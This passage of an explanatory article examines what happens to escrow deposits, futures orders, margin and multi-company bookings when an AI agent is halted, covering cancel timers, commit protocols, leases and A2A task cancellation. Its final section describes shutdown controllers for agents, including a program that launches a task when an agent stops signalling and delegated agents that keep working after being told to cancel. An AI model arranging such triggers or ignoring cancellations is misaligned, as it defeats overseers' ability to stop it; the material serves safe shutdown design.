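The freeze covered $219 million, according to *Chapter 11 Trustee's Sixteenth Status Report* (McWilliams, 2025). By April 2025, McWilliams, whom the bankruptcy court had put in charge of Synapse, understood that the banks had paid out the vast majority of that money. The CFPB found that some payments took more than eight months because the banks first had to reconcile their records with Synapse's.

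Some of the money was missing: in June 2024, McWilliams first estimated that the banks held about $180 million against $265 million owed, as Banking Dive reported. She later put the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal*, and the CFPB puts it at $60 million to $90 million. The halt probably didn't cause the shortfall, because the CFPB alleges that Synapse and Evolve had known of a deficit of tens of millions of dollars since at least September 2023. But the halt does explain why customers whose money was safely in a bank couldn't reach it for months.

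The court entered an agreed judgment with a $1 penalty in September 2025, according to the CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc*. That penalty let the CFPB compensate customers from a fund of other companies' fines. The CFPB has promised them $46 million, according to American Banker's *CFPB to refund $46 million to Synapse victims*. This is less than the lowest estimate of the shortfall.

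A blockchain escrow avoids part of this problem because the contract records who paid, how much, and for which job. The furniture maker's $2,000 can't get mixed up with another customer's money in a private ledger. The risk remains when an operator pools money. The Agentic Settlement Protocol has an optional mode that pays trusted sellers at once and draws refunds from a reserve the operator controls. If that operator failed, buyers awaiting refunds would depend on its reserve and its records. Those records might not survive for long. McWilliams gave the banks copies of Synapse's ledger and some other files, but found nobody willing to pay to preserve the rest of its data.

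### The $2,000 deposit after each halt

Suppose the agent paid the deposit just before it halted. The designer delivers on day 5, and the escrow's deadline is day 10.

| Halt | Refund default | Release default |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | No effect | No effect |
| 15 hours | No effect | No effect |
| 18 days | From day 10 the $2,000 can go back to the furniture maker, and the designer is unpaid | From day 10 the designer can collect the $2,000, and nobody has checked the design |

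The two shorter halts do no harm because the agent is back more than four days before the design arrives. They could matter if they came later. An agent that reviews the design on day 5 can lose 15 hours and still have more than four days left. If it leaves the review until ten hours before the deadline, a 15-hour halt has the same result as an 18-day one. So does a ten-minute halt if the agent planned to approve the design in the last five minutes.

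**After 18 days with a refund default,** an employee should first check whether anyone has triggered the refund. Under ERC-8183 the money may still be in the contract, in which case the company can review the design and have the agent accept it. If the refund has gone through and the design is good, the furniture maker should pay the designer the $2,000 directly, because the designer did the work on time and an expired escrow doesn't normally cancel the debt. The company also needs the designer's cooperation to get the files, since an ERC-8183 contract stores only a short reference to the work and the files may have gone to an account the company can't open. The fair is a week away, and the stand builder can't start without them.

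If the escrow releases the money by default, the designer probably has it by day 18. The halt has done no damage if the design is good. But if the stand is drawn a metre too wide, the furniture maker has a week to get it corrected and can no longer withhold payment as leverage. It can still demand a correction or a refund under the contract, but recovering $2,000 from a designer in another country could cost more than that.

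The better rule for this purchase is probably to refund the deposit if the designer delivers nothing and to release it if the designer delivers and nobody objects within five days. The furniture maker chose the agent and can arrange for an employee to step in, but the designer can do nothing about a halt at the buyer's end. The employee needs a key that can reject the design, an address outside the agent's account where the files arrive, and a reminder for day 8. A buyer dealing with an unknown designer might still insist that the deposit be refunded by default, and a cautious designer would then want an independent judge in place before starting work.

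## Open orders and trading positions

While the agent is off, the deposit in escrow stays at $2,000, but the €50,000 position in currency futures gains or loses value whenever the euro moves against the dollar. The order waiting at the exchange could also fill and make that position larger while nobody is watching.

Suppose the agent bought four small euro contracts, each for €12,500, at $1.10 to the euro. It bought them on an exchange run by CME Group, a Chicago company that dominates US futures trading. The furniture maker's holding, or position, is worth $55,000. The agent also left a resting order to buy two more contracts if the price falls to $1.08.

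### Orders that fill while the agent is off

The resting order costs nothing until another trader accepts (fills) it. It then becomes part of the position, which the company can exit early only by making an opposite trade.

A futures position also requires margin, a deposit the broker holds against losses. Suppose the furniture maker has deposited $2,500 and the broker requires at least $375 per contract, or $1,500 for four. If the euro falls to $1.08, the position loses $1,000 and the account drops to $1,500, which is just enough. But the resting order now fills too, which brings the company to six contracts and raises the requirement to $2,250, leaving the account $750 short. An order to buy below the current price fills only after the price has fallen, so it adds to the position when it is already losing money.

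How long an open order can still fill depends on its type. A day order expires when the trading session ends, a good-till-date order lasts until a set day, and a good-till-cancelled order stays open until somebody cancels it. After ten minutes, any of the three could still be open. After 18 days, a day order has expired, but a good-till-cancelled order can still fill.

The furniture maker bought the euros to pay for the fair, so a falling euro doesn't necessarily leave it poorer. At $1.08 the futures have lost $1,000, but €50,000 of bills will also cost $1,000 less. However, the broker takes the loss from the account every day, while the company gets the saving only when it pays the bills. If the company has given up on the fair, it has no bills to pay and no saving to offset the loss.

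### Half-built hedges

A hedge is a trade that offsets the risk of something else, and it often takes two steps. If the agent is halted between them, the company is left with a risk it did not mean to take.

Euro futures mostly expire in March, June, September and December. To keep cover for longer, an agent has to sell the expiring contracts and buy later ones. If it halts after selling but before buying, the company has no cover. If it halts after buying but before selling, the company has €100,000 of exposure until the older contracts expire. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on the evening of Friday 12 June, traders had only until Monday morning to sell the June euro contract. Anyone who still holds it after that must take delivery of the euros, although brokers usually close small customers' positions beforehand.

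Exchanges offer a way around this called a calendar spread, a single order that either sells one contract and buys the other or does neither. It gives the two trades the atomicity that Gray described for a database, because one exchange controls both. No such order exists when the trades take place on different exchanges. An agent might buy $55,000 of a cryptocurrency on one exchange and sell futures on it at another to earn the small difference in price. If it halts after the purchase but before selling the futures, the company is exposed to price changes on the full $55,000.

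### Cancelling orders when a connection drops

Many exchanges can cancel a trader's resting orders if the trader's computer stops communicating. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how this works on CME's system.

1. The trader's computer regularly sends a short message called a heartbeat, at an interval the trader chooses. If CME receives nothing for longer than that, it sends a test request.
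2. Any message counts as an answer. If none arrives by the end of the next interval, CME treats the connection as dead and closes it.
3. CME looks up the resting orders registered to that connection and trader, and sends a command to cancel them.
4. When the trader reconnects, CME reports the cancellations. If an order had already filled completely, the cancellation came too late and CME says so.

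CME's cancel-on-disconnect feature tries to cancel a trader's open orders when the connection drops, except for good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders. It is on by default for new connections, and only administrators at a clearing firm, the company that guarantees the trader's trades, can turn it off. Cancellation fails during the short periods before a market opens when CME accepts no cancellations, and the trader then has to try to cancel the orders again later.

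An orderly logout doesn't trigger CME's cancel-on-disconnect feature, so a harness that crashes may leave fewer orders behind than one that an employee shuts down properly. If CME cuts off a connection for disruptive behaviour, the orders stay active unless the trader has enabled the feature, according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*.

Cancel-on-disconnect has a bigger gap for AI agents. If the model provider suspends service, the harness may keep sending heartbeats, so the exchange would detect no problem. A furniture maker would also normally trade through a broker, whose connection to CME would stay up even if the furniture maker's own machine were destroyed. Cancel-on-disconnect mainly protects firms that connect to the exchange directly.

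### Timers that cancel orders unless renewed

A cancel timer is a simpler way to handle trading software that stops sending messages. The software asks the exchange to cancel all its open orders after, say, 60 seconds, and keeps sending new requests that restart the countdown. If the requests stop, the exchange cancels the orders when the countdown ends. The orders work like a lease, a right that expires unless its holder renews it.

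Several cryptocurrency exchanges offer such timers. Kraken suggests a 60-second limit renewed every 15 to 30 seconds, so that a brief network fault doesn't cancel anything. For futures, Kraken's *Dead man's switch* recommends renewing slightly more often. BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* gives an example with similar settings, and WhiteBIT's *Sync kill-switch timer* lets the user choose a limit for each market. Cboe's futures exchange in Chicago uses heartbeats, as CME does, but its cancellations can include longer-lasting orders, according to *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*.

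| Exchange | What triggers the cancellation | Time allowed | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME Group | No answer to a test request | Two heartbeat intervals, roughly | Day orders only |
| Cboe | Two silent heartbeat intervals | At least 10 seconds | Day orders, and longer-lasting ones if the trader chooses |
| Kraken | Nobody renews the timer | 60 seconds suggested | All orders in the account |
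| BitMEX | Nobody renews the timer | 60 seconds in its example | All orders |
| WhiteBIT | Nobody renews the timer | 5 seconds to 10 minutes | All orders in one market |

A timer helps only if its renewal depends on the part that has failed. If the harness renews it automatically every 15 seconds, the orders will stay open through an 18-day suspension of the model. The harness should renew the timer only if the model has replied recently. But a model can take more than a minute on a difficult step, so a 60-second limit would sometimes cancel orders while the agent was working normally. A limit of several minutes would suit an agent that trades rarely.

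After Kraken's timer expires, the protection stays off until the agent sets a new timer, so a restarted agent that places orders without setting one is unprotected. Kraken's description also makes no exception for orders that protect a position, so a timer that cancels everything could remove an order meant to limit losses.

### Stop-loss orders and forced liquidation

A stop-loss order limits a loss by selling the position if the price falls far enough. The agent could place one at $1.07, where the four contracts would have lost $1,500. Once the euro trades at that price, the order sells either at the best price available or only at or above a set minimum, depending on its type.

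The protective order has to be held at the exchange or the broker. If the agent or its harness watches the price and plans to sell when it reaches $1.07, a halt removes the protection. The order also has to be good-till-cancelled, since a day order would expire before the next session.

Even a well-placed stop doesn't guarantee the price. Euro futures close on Friday afternoon and reopen on Sunday evening, Chicago time. If bad news over the weekend makes them reopen at $1.05, a stop at $1.07 sells near $1.05 and the loss is about $2,500. A stop with a minimum price might not sell at all. A stop can also stay active after the position is closed. If an employee closes the position by hand and overlooks the stop, a later fall in the euro triggers it, and the company sells €50,000 that it doesn't have.

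If nobody limits the loss on a position that a halted agent left open, the broker or exchange eventually will. A futures broker revalues the account at least once a day. When the balance is below the required margin, the broker asks for more money, often with a deadline of a day or less. If nobody pays, it closes some or all of the position. Brokers' agreements usually let them do this without waiting for an answer. If the margin call goes to an address that only the halted agent reads, nobody will know to pay.

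Cryptocurrency exchanges generally don't call a trader for more margin before closing a position. Their software revalues positions continuously and starts closing one as soon as its margin falls below the minimum. If the software can't close the position at a price that covers the loss, the exchange draws on a reserve fund. If the fund isn't enough, many exchanges close the positions of traders on the winning side, a step called auto-deleveraging. This can break a trader's hedge even though the trader did nothing wrong.

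### What regulated kill switches must do

Financial regulators require some trading firms to have a kill switch, and a common criticism is that these switches cancel orders but leave positions open. The criticism is correct for the European rule. Article 12 of EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses, and to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. The article doesn't mention positions. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU markets regulator ESMA, also describes the duty as an ability to pull outstanding orders.

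*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* likewise requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at its request if the member is technically unable to do so itself. This would help a broker whose systems had failed, but the furniture maker isn't a member of any exchange and would have to go through its broker.

The American rule requires less than the criticism implies. Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in *Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2010), requires brokers with direct market access to have controls that limit the resulting financial exposure. These controls must block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like errors or duplicates. The rule doesn't explicitly require a switch that cancels resting orders or closes positions. It also covers only securities, which include shares,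 options on them and some digital assets, according to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*. Currency futures fall under a different regulator, so the rule wouldn't apply to the €50,000.

There is good reason to treat orders and positions differently, because cancelling an order needs no other trader and costs nothing, while closing a position needs a buyer at some price. A broker who uses the kill switch also may not know that a position is covering somebody's bills. But a switch that blocks new orders can leave the owner unable to close a position, since selling euros, for example, takes a new order. A firm that gives an agent a kill switch should still let a person place orders that reduce the position.

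### Three times when holders could not act

There is no well-documented case of an AI agent being halted with an open position. The closest examples are failures of brokers and exchanges, and a crash that happened too fast for the people affected to react.

The trading app Robinhood stopped working when the US stock market opened on Monday 2 March 2020. It was down for nearly 17 hours and for another two on Tuesday, according to ATM Marketplace's *Robinhood to offer case-by-case compenstion after trading app outages* (2020). InvestmentNews reported that the Dow Jones index rose by 1,294 points that Monday, a record at the time. A customer called Finson held $113,000 of put options, which gain value when a share price falls. He told Fortune (2020) that his balance fell by $52,000 by the close. Before the market opened, he had placed an order to sell some of the options and had received a confirmation.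 About four hours later Robinhood told him it had cancelled the order. An AI agent restarting from its transcript could likewise mistake a confirmed order for a completed sale.

In June 2021 FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, fined Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million plus interest (FINRA, 2021). The case also covered misleading information and customers whom Robinhood should not have approved for options trading, so these figures overstate the penalty for the outage. A group of US states later reached a settlement with Robinhood of up to $10.2 million, according to California's financial regulator (DFPI, 2023).

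Robinhood's customers couldn't trade because their broker was unavailable. When an agent halts, the broker is still open, and an employee with a password can sell the position in minutes. But the broker has done nothing wrong, so the furniture maker has little prospect of getting restitution from it.

CME's markets stopped on the evening of Thursday 27 November 2025 after the cooling system failed at the data centre outside Chicago that runs them. The centre's owner said staff had not followed the procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025). CME expected a short interruption and decided not to switch to its backup site (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb*, 2025). Doherty and colleagues put the outage at 10 hours, while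 Reuters, using LSEG data, counted more than 11 (The Financial Express, *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage*, 2025). Investors who needed to move positions from one month's contract to the next could not.

Four days earlier, CME had changed how it handles resting orders if it switches sites. It used to cancel good-till-cancelled and good-till-date orders, but it now keeps them and their place in the queue (CME Group, 2025). The outage didn't test this change because CME never switched sites. When one of its currency markets reopened, CME cancelled day orders but kept every good-till-cancelled order it had acknowledged, according to a notice in IG's *Pricing issue with CME exchange* (2025). If an agent had placed one of those orders and was also off that morning, its order would have been live in a market whose price had moved overnight.

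While CME was down, nobody could trade there, so no resting order could fill. A halted agent is worse off in this respect because other traders can still fill its orders.

The third case is the fall in cryptocurrency prices on 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. CoinGlass, which collects data from exchanges, counted more than $19 billion of forced liquidations in about a day. The figure is unofficial, and not all exchanges report liquidations in full. Many of the traders were presumably awake with working software, but prices fell too fast for them to add margin. A halted agent can't add margin at all, so it could lose its position in a much slower fall.

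### How far the €50,000 can move

A standard deviation gives a rough idea of how much the position might gain or lose. If *V* is the value of the position, *s* the daily volatility and *n* the number of trading days, it is

*V* × *s* × √*n*.

At a daily volatility of 0.5%, a $55,000 position in euros has a one-day standard deviation of $275. The long halt lasts 18 calendar days, or about 13 trading days, so its standard deviation is $275 × √13, or about $990. The last column of the table shows a position of the same size in a cryptocurrency that moves 4% a day and trades seven days a week.

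| Halt | Euro futures | Volatile cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | $23 | $180 |
| 15 hours | $220 | $1,700 |
| 18 days | $990 | $9,300 |

The calculation assumes that volatility and position size stay constant, that each day's price move is independent of the last, and that prices have no trend. For the two shorter halts, the euro figures also assume a 23-hour trading day and a halt that falls entirely within trading hours. If price changes follow a bell curve, the result lies within one standard deviation about two-thirds of the time. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, and those days tend to cluster, so the table understates the worst cases.

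Under the same assumptions, the resting order has roughly a 31% chance of filling. The order is at $1.08, two cents below the starting price, which is almost exactly one standard deviation over 13 trading days. The euro therefore has about a 16% chance of ending the period below $1.08. It is about twice as likely to touch $1.08 at some point, because a price that has just reached a level is equally likely to finish above or below it. So in nearly one long halt in three, the furniture maker would come back to six contracts and an account that had been short of margin.

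Borrowing changes the cryptocurrency figure. Suppose the agent put down $5,500 for its $55,000 position and borrowed the rest, and the exchange closes the position when a 10% fall has used up the $5,500. The chance that the price falls that far at some point is about 56% over 18 days and well below 1% over 15 hours. The owner would then lose the $5,500 and have no position left if the price recovered.

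After ten minutes, the agent only needs to check whether its order has filled before placing another. After 15 hours, an employee should have called the broker to cancel the order and confirm the margin. After 18 days, somebody has to find out whether the contracts still exist. If the fair is going ahead, the company still needs about €50,000 and should keep or replace its cover; otherwise, it should sell any contracts it still holds.

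### When many agents halt together

An owner could instruct a broker to close the position automatically whenever the agent halts. When one small company does this, it has almost no effect on the market. But if a model provider stops thousands of trading agents at once, brokers following the same instruction could send thousands of sell orders within a minute.

How much harm this does depends on whether the agents hold similar positions. Every futures contract has a buyer and a seller, and if the halted agents hold both sides equally, their closing trades largely match each other. But agents built on the same model and reading the same news might well be on the same side, and then most of them would be selling to the remaining traders.

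There might not be many buyers left, since the CME outage suggests that one failure can reduce trading in other markets. Without CME's futures prices, at least one firm stopped quoting currencies, according to *CME futures outage caused FX spot pricing problems*. A fund manager told Doherty and colleagues that trading in US government bonds was "noticeably thinner and wider", meaning fewer offers and bigger gaps between buying and selling prices. Some market makers held back even after CME reopened. In a mass halt, cancel timers could add to the shortage of buyers by removing many agents' buy orders at about the same time.

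A rule of thumb from studies of large trades is that selling a share *f* of a day's volume moves the price by about √*f* times the daily volatility. If the halted agents' net sales came to 10% of a day's trading, the price would move by about a third of its daily volatility. On a $55,000 position, that would cost about $90 for the euros and $700 for the cryptocurrency. Those studies cover sales spread over hours or days, and selling everything in one minute would cost far more.

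Judging by the table, paying $700 to avoid the risk is reasonable in an 18-day halt but not in a ten-minute one, at least if the position is a bet. But nobody knows at the start how long a halt will last, as Anthropic's customers found in June. Waiting an hour or two before selling would avoid needless trades in most short outages. Spreading the sales over the following day, with each owner starting at a random time, would avoid a rush to sell.

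Leaving every position open is also unsafe if the agents have borrowed heavily. A moderate fall in prices could push many accounts below their margin requirements at about the same time, and the exchanges would then sell the positions while prices were already falling. Heavily leveraged positions are the best candidates for gradual automatic closing, and owners can reduce the need for it by limiting borrowing from the start.

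The furniture maker's euro position should stay open. Selling the euros would bring back the currency risk that the company bought them to remove, and with enough margin in the account, the position can stay open until an employee takes over. The resting order should be cancelled, because that puts no selling pressure on the market and keeps the position from growing. The agent should have made it a day order, which expires at the end of the trading day.

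## Tasks that several agents must finish together

The carrier's agent has set aside a truck for the furniture maker, and the builder's agent has reserved a crew to build its stand. Both are waiting for the furniture maker's agent to confirm, so halting that agent also ties up the other companies' truck and crew. The furniture and the stand are no use at a trade fair without each other, so the furniture maker wants both bookings or neither.

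### Orphans in distributed computing

Computer scientists were using the word "orphan" decades before anyone built AI agents. In Walker's (1984) *Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, an orphan arises when a program on one machine asks a second machine to do some work and the first machine then crashes. The work continues even though the program that requested it is gone. If the carrier's agent is still planning a route for the furniture maker, that planning is an orphan in this older sense, and the truck it has set aside is an orphaned commitment. Walker argues for getting rid of orphans because they waste resources and can read inconsistent data. For example, the carrier's agent might plan a route to the original hall after the fair has changed it.

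Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, had already studied several remedies. One is extermination, in which the caller's machine logs every call before making it and, after a crash, uses the log to kill whatever is still running on other machines. Another is expiry, in which each call stops after a fixed time unless it gets an extension. Extermination does nothing until the caller restarts, which in a long halt is day 18. Expiry works even if the caller never returns, because the machine doing the work tracks the time.

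Argus, a system from MIT for programs that run on several machines, took a third approach. Machines attached information about orphans to their ordinary messages, so that the recipient could destroy an orphan before it read inconsistent data. Walker's algorithm for this never destroyed work that somebody still wanted. But a later thesis, *Performance Measurement of Orphan Detection in the Argus System*, describes it as impractical because it added an unreasonable amount of data to the messages. The method also requires every machine to run compatible software, which a freight company and a stand builder are unlikely to do.

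### Two-phase commit

To get the stand built, the companies have to reach the same decision; removing leftover work isn't enough. The classic method is two-phase commit, which Gray and Lamport (2004) describe and try to improve in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*. One program acts as coordinator. If the furniture maker's agent took that role, the booking would go as follows.

1. **Prepare.** The agent asks the carrier and the builder whether they can do the job on the fair's dates.
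2. **Vote.** A company that can do it saves its promise in a durable log, sets aside the truck or crew, and votes yes. A company that can't votes no.
3. **Decide.** If both vote yes, the agent writes "commit" in its own log and tells them. If either votes no or takes too long to answer, the agent tells both to abort.
4. **Acknowledge.** Each company carries out the decision and reports back, after which the agent can delete its record.

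A company can withdraw until it votes yes. After that it can't go ahead alone, because the other company may have voted no. It can't withdraw either, because the agent may have logged the commitment and told the other company to start. The options open to the carrier and the builder therefore depend on when the agent is halted.

| When the agent halts | What the carrier and builder can do |
|---|---|
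| Before either has voted | Both can walk away |
| After only the carrier has voted yes | The builder can refuse, which frees the carrier too |
| After both have voted yes, before either hears the decision | Both have to wait |
| After telling only the carrier to go ahead | The builder can learn the decision by asking the carrier |
| After telling both | Nothing is left to decide |

In the middle row, the carrier and the builder can't learn the decision from each other, because the only record is in the halted agent's log. The outcome in the fourth row depends on the carrier still being available. If the carrier stops at the same time as the agent, the builder is stuck as well. *Consus* (2016), which proposes a different commit protocol, likewise describes two-phase commit as unavailable when the coordinating client fails and as breaking down entirely when a server fails along with the client.

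A blocked database keeps some records locked, usually for a short time, whereas a blocked carrier turns away customers. Atomix, the layer between agents and their tools, has a similar weakness because if one agent hangs, later transactions on the same resource have to wait. Mohammadi and colleagues accept such stalls to preserve consistency, and leave time limits to the program managing the agents.

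### Skeen's result and one-sided decisions

In 1981 the computer scientist Dale Skeen worked out which protocols can avoid blocking when a machine fails. In these protocols, a participant must never be in a state where one of the others might already have committed while another might have aborted. Also, no participant may commit until all of them know that everyone voted yes. Two-phase commit breaks both rules because a participant that has voted yes knows only its own vote.

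Three-phase commit adds a round to fix this. The coordinator first tells everyone that all the votes were yes, and commits only after they have confirmed receiving the message. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) says that the decision is to abort if the coordinator crashes before it has all the confirmations, and to commit if it has them all. The method assumes the survivors can tell a crashed machine from a broken connection. If the link between the carrier and the builder fails, each might conclude the other has crashed, and they could make opposite decisions. Skeen and Michael Stonebraker later proved that no protocol can rule out blocking when a network splits and loses messages.

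In practice, a blocked participant can stop waiting and decide alone whether to commit, which database engineers call a heuristic decision. XA, an industry standard for transactions across several databases, has codes for reporting these decisions, including one for when some participants committed and others didn't. After a mixed result, someone has to repair the damage by hand.

The carrier may earn more by deciding alone. Suppose the furniture maker's job would pay $1,800, another customer offers $1,500 for the truck today, and nobody will want it later. Waiting earns more on average only if the chance that the furniture maker confirms is above 1,500/1,800, or about 83%. Ten minutes of silence hardly changes that chance, but two days might. If the carrier guesses wrong, it also harms others. The builder may already have its confirmation and turn up to build a stand for furniture that nobody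 will deliver.

### Several coordinators instead of one

Gray and Lamport's solution, Paxos Commit, stores the votes on several machines. With 2*F* + 1 machines, it can make progress as long as *F* + 1 are working, so it can lose one machine out of three or two out of five.

The carrier and the builder send their votes to these machines, and each machine saves the votes before passing them to a leader. Once a majority has saved a yes from both companies, the leader announces that the booking is going ahead. If the leader stops, another takes over and reads the votes saved by a majority. Any two majorities share at least one machine, so the new leader will find any vote that a majority had saved. It must keep any vote that might already have been final. If a company has no such vote, the new leader tries to record an abort for that company.

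Earlier fixes also appointed a replacement coordinator, but Gray and Lamport found none with a complete algorithm and a proof that it met a clear standard. One well-known textbook didn't explain what a participant should do if two machines claimed to be the coordinator. Under Paxos Commit, two machines acting as leader at the same time can delay a decision but can't cause conflicting ones.

Tolerating one failure adds a modest number of messages. For a transaction with five participants, the total rises from 12 to 17, or to 20 in a faster version, assuming some of the programs share machines. An alternative is to keep two-phase commit but run each participant on a group of machines that can survive a failure. According to *Consus*, Google's Spanner database works this way, and *The Computer System Trail* often favors this approach over three-phase commit.

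### When agents fail together

Paxos Commit keeps decisions consistent even if every machine stops, but it stalls whenever fewer than a majority are working. How often that happens depends on whether the machines fail independently. If each is down a fraction *p* of the time for its own reasons, at least two out of three are down for

3*p*² − 2*p*³

of the time. At *p* = 1% this is about 0.03%, or two and a half hours a year.

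If all three coordinators were AI agents running on Fable 5, the suspension in June would have stopped them all for 18 days, which is 4.9% of a year and more than 160 times the figure above. Five coordinators would have done no better. A backup model would help only if the same decision didn't stop it too. An account suspension like Belo's would stop both.

The coordinator doesn't need a model. An agent may need judgment to choose a carrier or negotiate a price, but once the votes are in, an ordinary program can count them, check the time and send the result. The agent should finish any work that needs a model before asking for binding votes, then leave the last round to a program that a model provider can't stop. That program should run outside the provider's account, preferably on machines belonging to a different company from the one that hosts the harness. If it runs on the harness's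 machine, one crash can still stop both.

The same applies to the carrier and the builder. If the carrier's agent is the only program that can release the truck, and it runs on the suspended model, the truck stays reserved until somebody notices.

Running one of three coordinating programs at each company would prevent any one company from blocking the others. But Gray and Lamport assume that machines fail only by stopping, and a carrier that regretted its price might have a reason to misreport a vote. A neutral operator such as a freight marketplace could run the coordinator, though the companies would then depend on that operator staying online. For a booking worth a few thousand dollars, one reliable server and a deadline are probably enough.

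### Leases and how long they should last

A deadline can also free the carrier without anyone having to guess. In 1989 Cary Gray (not the Gray of two-phase commit) and David Cheriton proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, nobody can change the file without that computer's approval. If the computer crashes, the server waits for the lease to run out and then allows the change. A short lease reduces this wait, but a long one needs fewer renewal messages. In the system they studied, a lease of about ten seconds gave most of the benefit.

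A carrier could offer its truck on the same terms. If a lease lasts *L* and the agent renews it every *r*, the lease has between *L* − *r* and *L* left when the agent halts, so it is certain to outlast only halts shorter than *L* − *r*.

| Lease and renewal | Ten minutes | 15 hours | 18 days | Longest wait if the agent never returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes, renewed every 10 | Survives | Lapses | Lapses | 30 minutes |
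| 48 hours, renewed every 12 | Survives | Survives | Lapses | 2 days |
| 21 days, renewed daily | Survives | Survives | Survives | 21 days |

The furniture maker would like the last of these, but the carrier would have good reason to refuse or to charge for it. If the fair were 25 days away and the carrier waited 21 days and didn't get the job, it would have four days to find another customer.

A harness that renews the lease automatically could keep it going through an 18-day model suspension, as with an exchange's cancel timer. That suits a furniture maker whose employee is about to take over, but it defeats the lease's purpose for the carrier, so the carrier might limit the number of renewals.

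Leases provide less consistency than two-phase commit. If the confirmation reaches the carrier just before the carrier's lease ends but reaches the builder just after the builder's lease ends, the furniture maker has a truck but no crew. To avoid this, the coordinator needs an early cut-off like the one for committing in the Agentic Settlement Protocol. If *M* is the longest a message can take, and the two leases end at *t*₁ and *t*₂, the coordinator must decide before min(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *M*. Nobody can guarantee *M* across the open internet, so a small risk remains, but a carrier would probably prefer that risk to an unlimited wait. A saga also avoids long reservations, by completing each step immediately and compensating for it later if necessary.

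### Herstatt Bank and payment-versus-payment

A lease can free a truck, but it can't return money that one side has already paid. On 26 June 1974 West German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Some banks had already paid it Deutsche marks that day and expected dollars in exchange. The German payment system had closed, but it was still morning in New York and the dollars had not gone out. Herstatt's correspondent bank in New York then stopped payments from Herstatt's account. The other banks could not reverse their own payments and became creditors of the failed bank for the dollars they were owed.

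The regulators succeeded in stopping Herstatt, but they harmed other banks by stopping it between two payments that each side had treated as one exchange.

The remedy, payment-versus-payment, makes each payment conditional on the other. CLS, which began settling currency trades in 2002, holds accounts for both banks in both currencies and makes both transfers or neither. This works because one institution controls both sides of the trade, as with a calendar spread on a futures exchange. A bank whose partner fails keeps its marks but still has to obtain dollars at the current price.

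The furniture maker could apply the same principle to its deposits by using an escrow service that released them to the carrier and the builder only if both confirmed by a deadline. It would then not pay for a truck without a crew. But the escrow controls only the money, so the furniture maker might get its deposits back and still have nobody to build the stand.

### Cancelled and abandoned tasks in Agent2Agent

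Agents from different companies also need a common way to tell each other what they are holding and for how long. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), Google released the standard in April 2025, version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026, and the standard moved to the Agentic AI Foundation that August.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines each piece of delegated work as a task with an identifier and a status. Four of the nine possible statuses are final: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. A builder's agent waiting for the furniture maker would probably set the task to "input required". Closing the connection that the furniture maker's agent uses to follow the task doesn't end the task, so after a ten-minute halt the agent can reconnect and pick it up again. After a longer halt,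 the builder may still be waiting, because the standard task record has a time stamp for the latest status but no field for a deadline.

A customer can ask to cancel a task, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the cancellation will succeed. The work may already be finished, or the other agent may not support cancellation at that stage. Repeating the request is safe. A request to cancel a finished task returns an error, so the furniture maker would at least learn that the request came too late.

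An agent can keep working after a message says its task was canceled. Software from Agno, which makes tools for building agents, returns the status "canceled" to acknowledge the request, but Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* says this doesn't prove an active worker has stopped. Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel* describes cancellation as cooperative, so the other agent has to take part. Google Cloud's A2A reference, *Package a2a.v1*, tells customers to expect no more updates after a supported cancellation, so the furniture maker might hear nothing further even if a worker had kept going. The furniture maker should ask the carrier to confirm that the truck is free and that no charge is due.

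Version 1.0 also lets a customer list its tasks. Previously, a customer that lost its task identifiers also lost the work, as Ghumare points out. A furniture maker whose transcript was locked in a suspended account could now log in to the carrier's service with another program and find the booking, as long as it still had the login and the carrier still had the task. The standard developer kit stores tasks in memory by default, so restarting the carrier's server would erase them unless its developers had connected a database.

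Notifications are not a reliable safeguard, because a warning sent to a halted harness could get lost. The carrier's agent must try at least once to deliver each update to an address the customer has registered, but it may give up after repeated failures.

Companies could add leases themselves, because A2A allows extensions and lets an agent require its customers to support one. A lease extension would need a deadline, a way to renew it and a rule for what happens when it passes. The Model Context Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has a similar feature that lets a task have a time to live, after which the receiver may delete the task and its results. But deleting the record doesn't necessarily release the truck the task reserved.

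### Coordinated shutdown of delegated work

If the furniture maker itself stops the agent, it can first deal with the work the agent delegated. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) proposes a way to do this in tests of AI agents. The test system records everything each agent starts or delegates and the permissions it uses, and keeps those records where the agents can't change them. At shutdown, a controller uses the records to cancel running and pending work, disable schedules and revoke access. A separate program then checks whether anything is still running or could restart.

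The order of steps matters when stopping an agent would trigger an action. Lu describes a program that starts a task if it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. The controller has to disable that program before stopping the agent. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. A lease is also a trigger, because the carrier releases the truck when the renewals end. A furniture maker that still wants the truck should have an employee or another program renewing the lease before it stops the agent, and otherwise should cancel while the agent's login still works.

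Lu's method suits a test environment better than a market because an evaluator can control everything inside the test. Lu accepts that a shutdown may be unable to undo an effect on another organisation's system. The furniture maker doesn't control the carrier or the builder, so a shutdown program can only send them cancellations and check the replies. Even inside a test, if records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work to be sure of stopping the right tasks.

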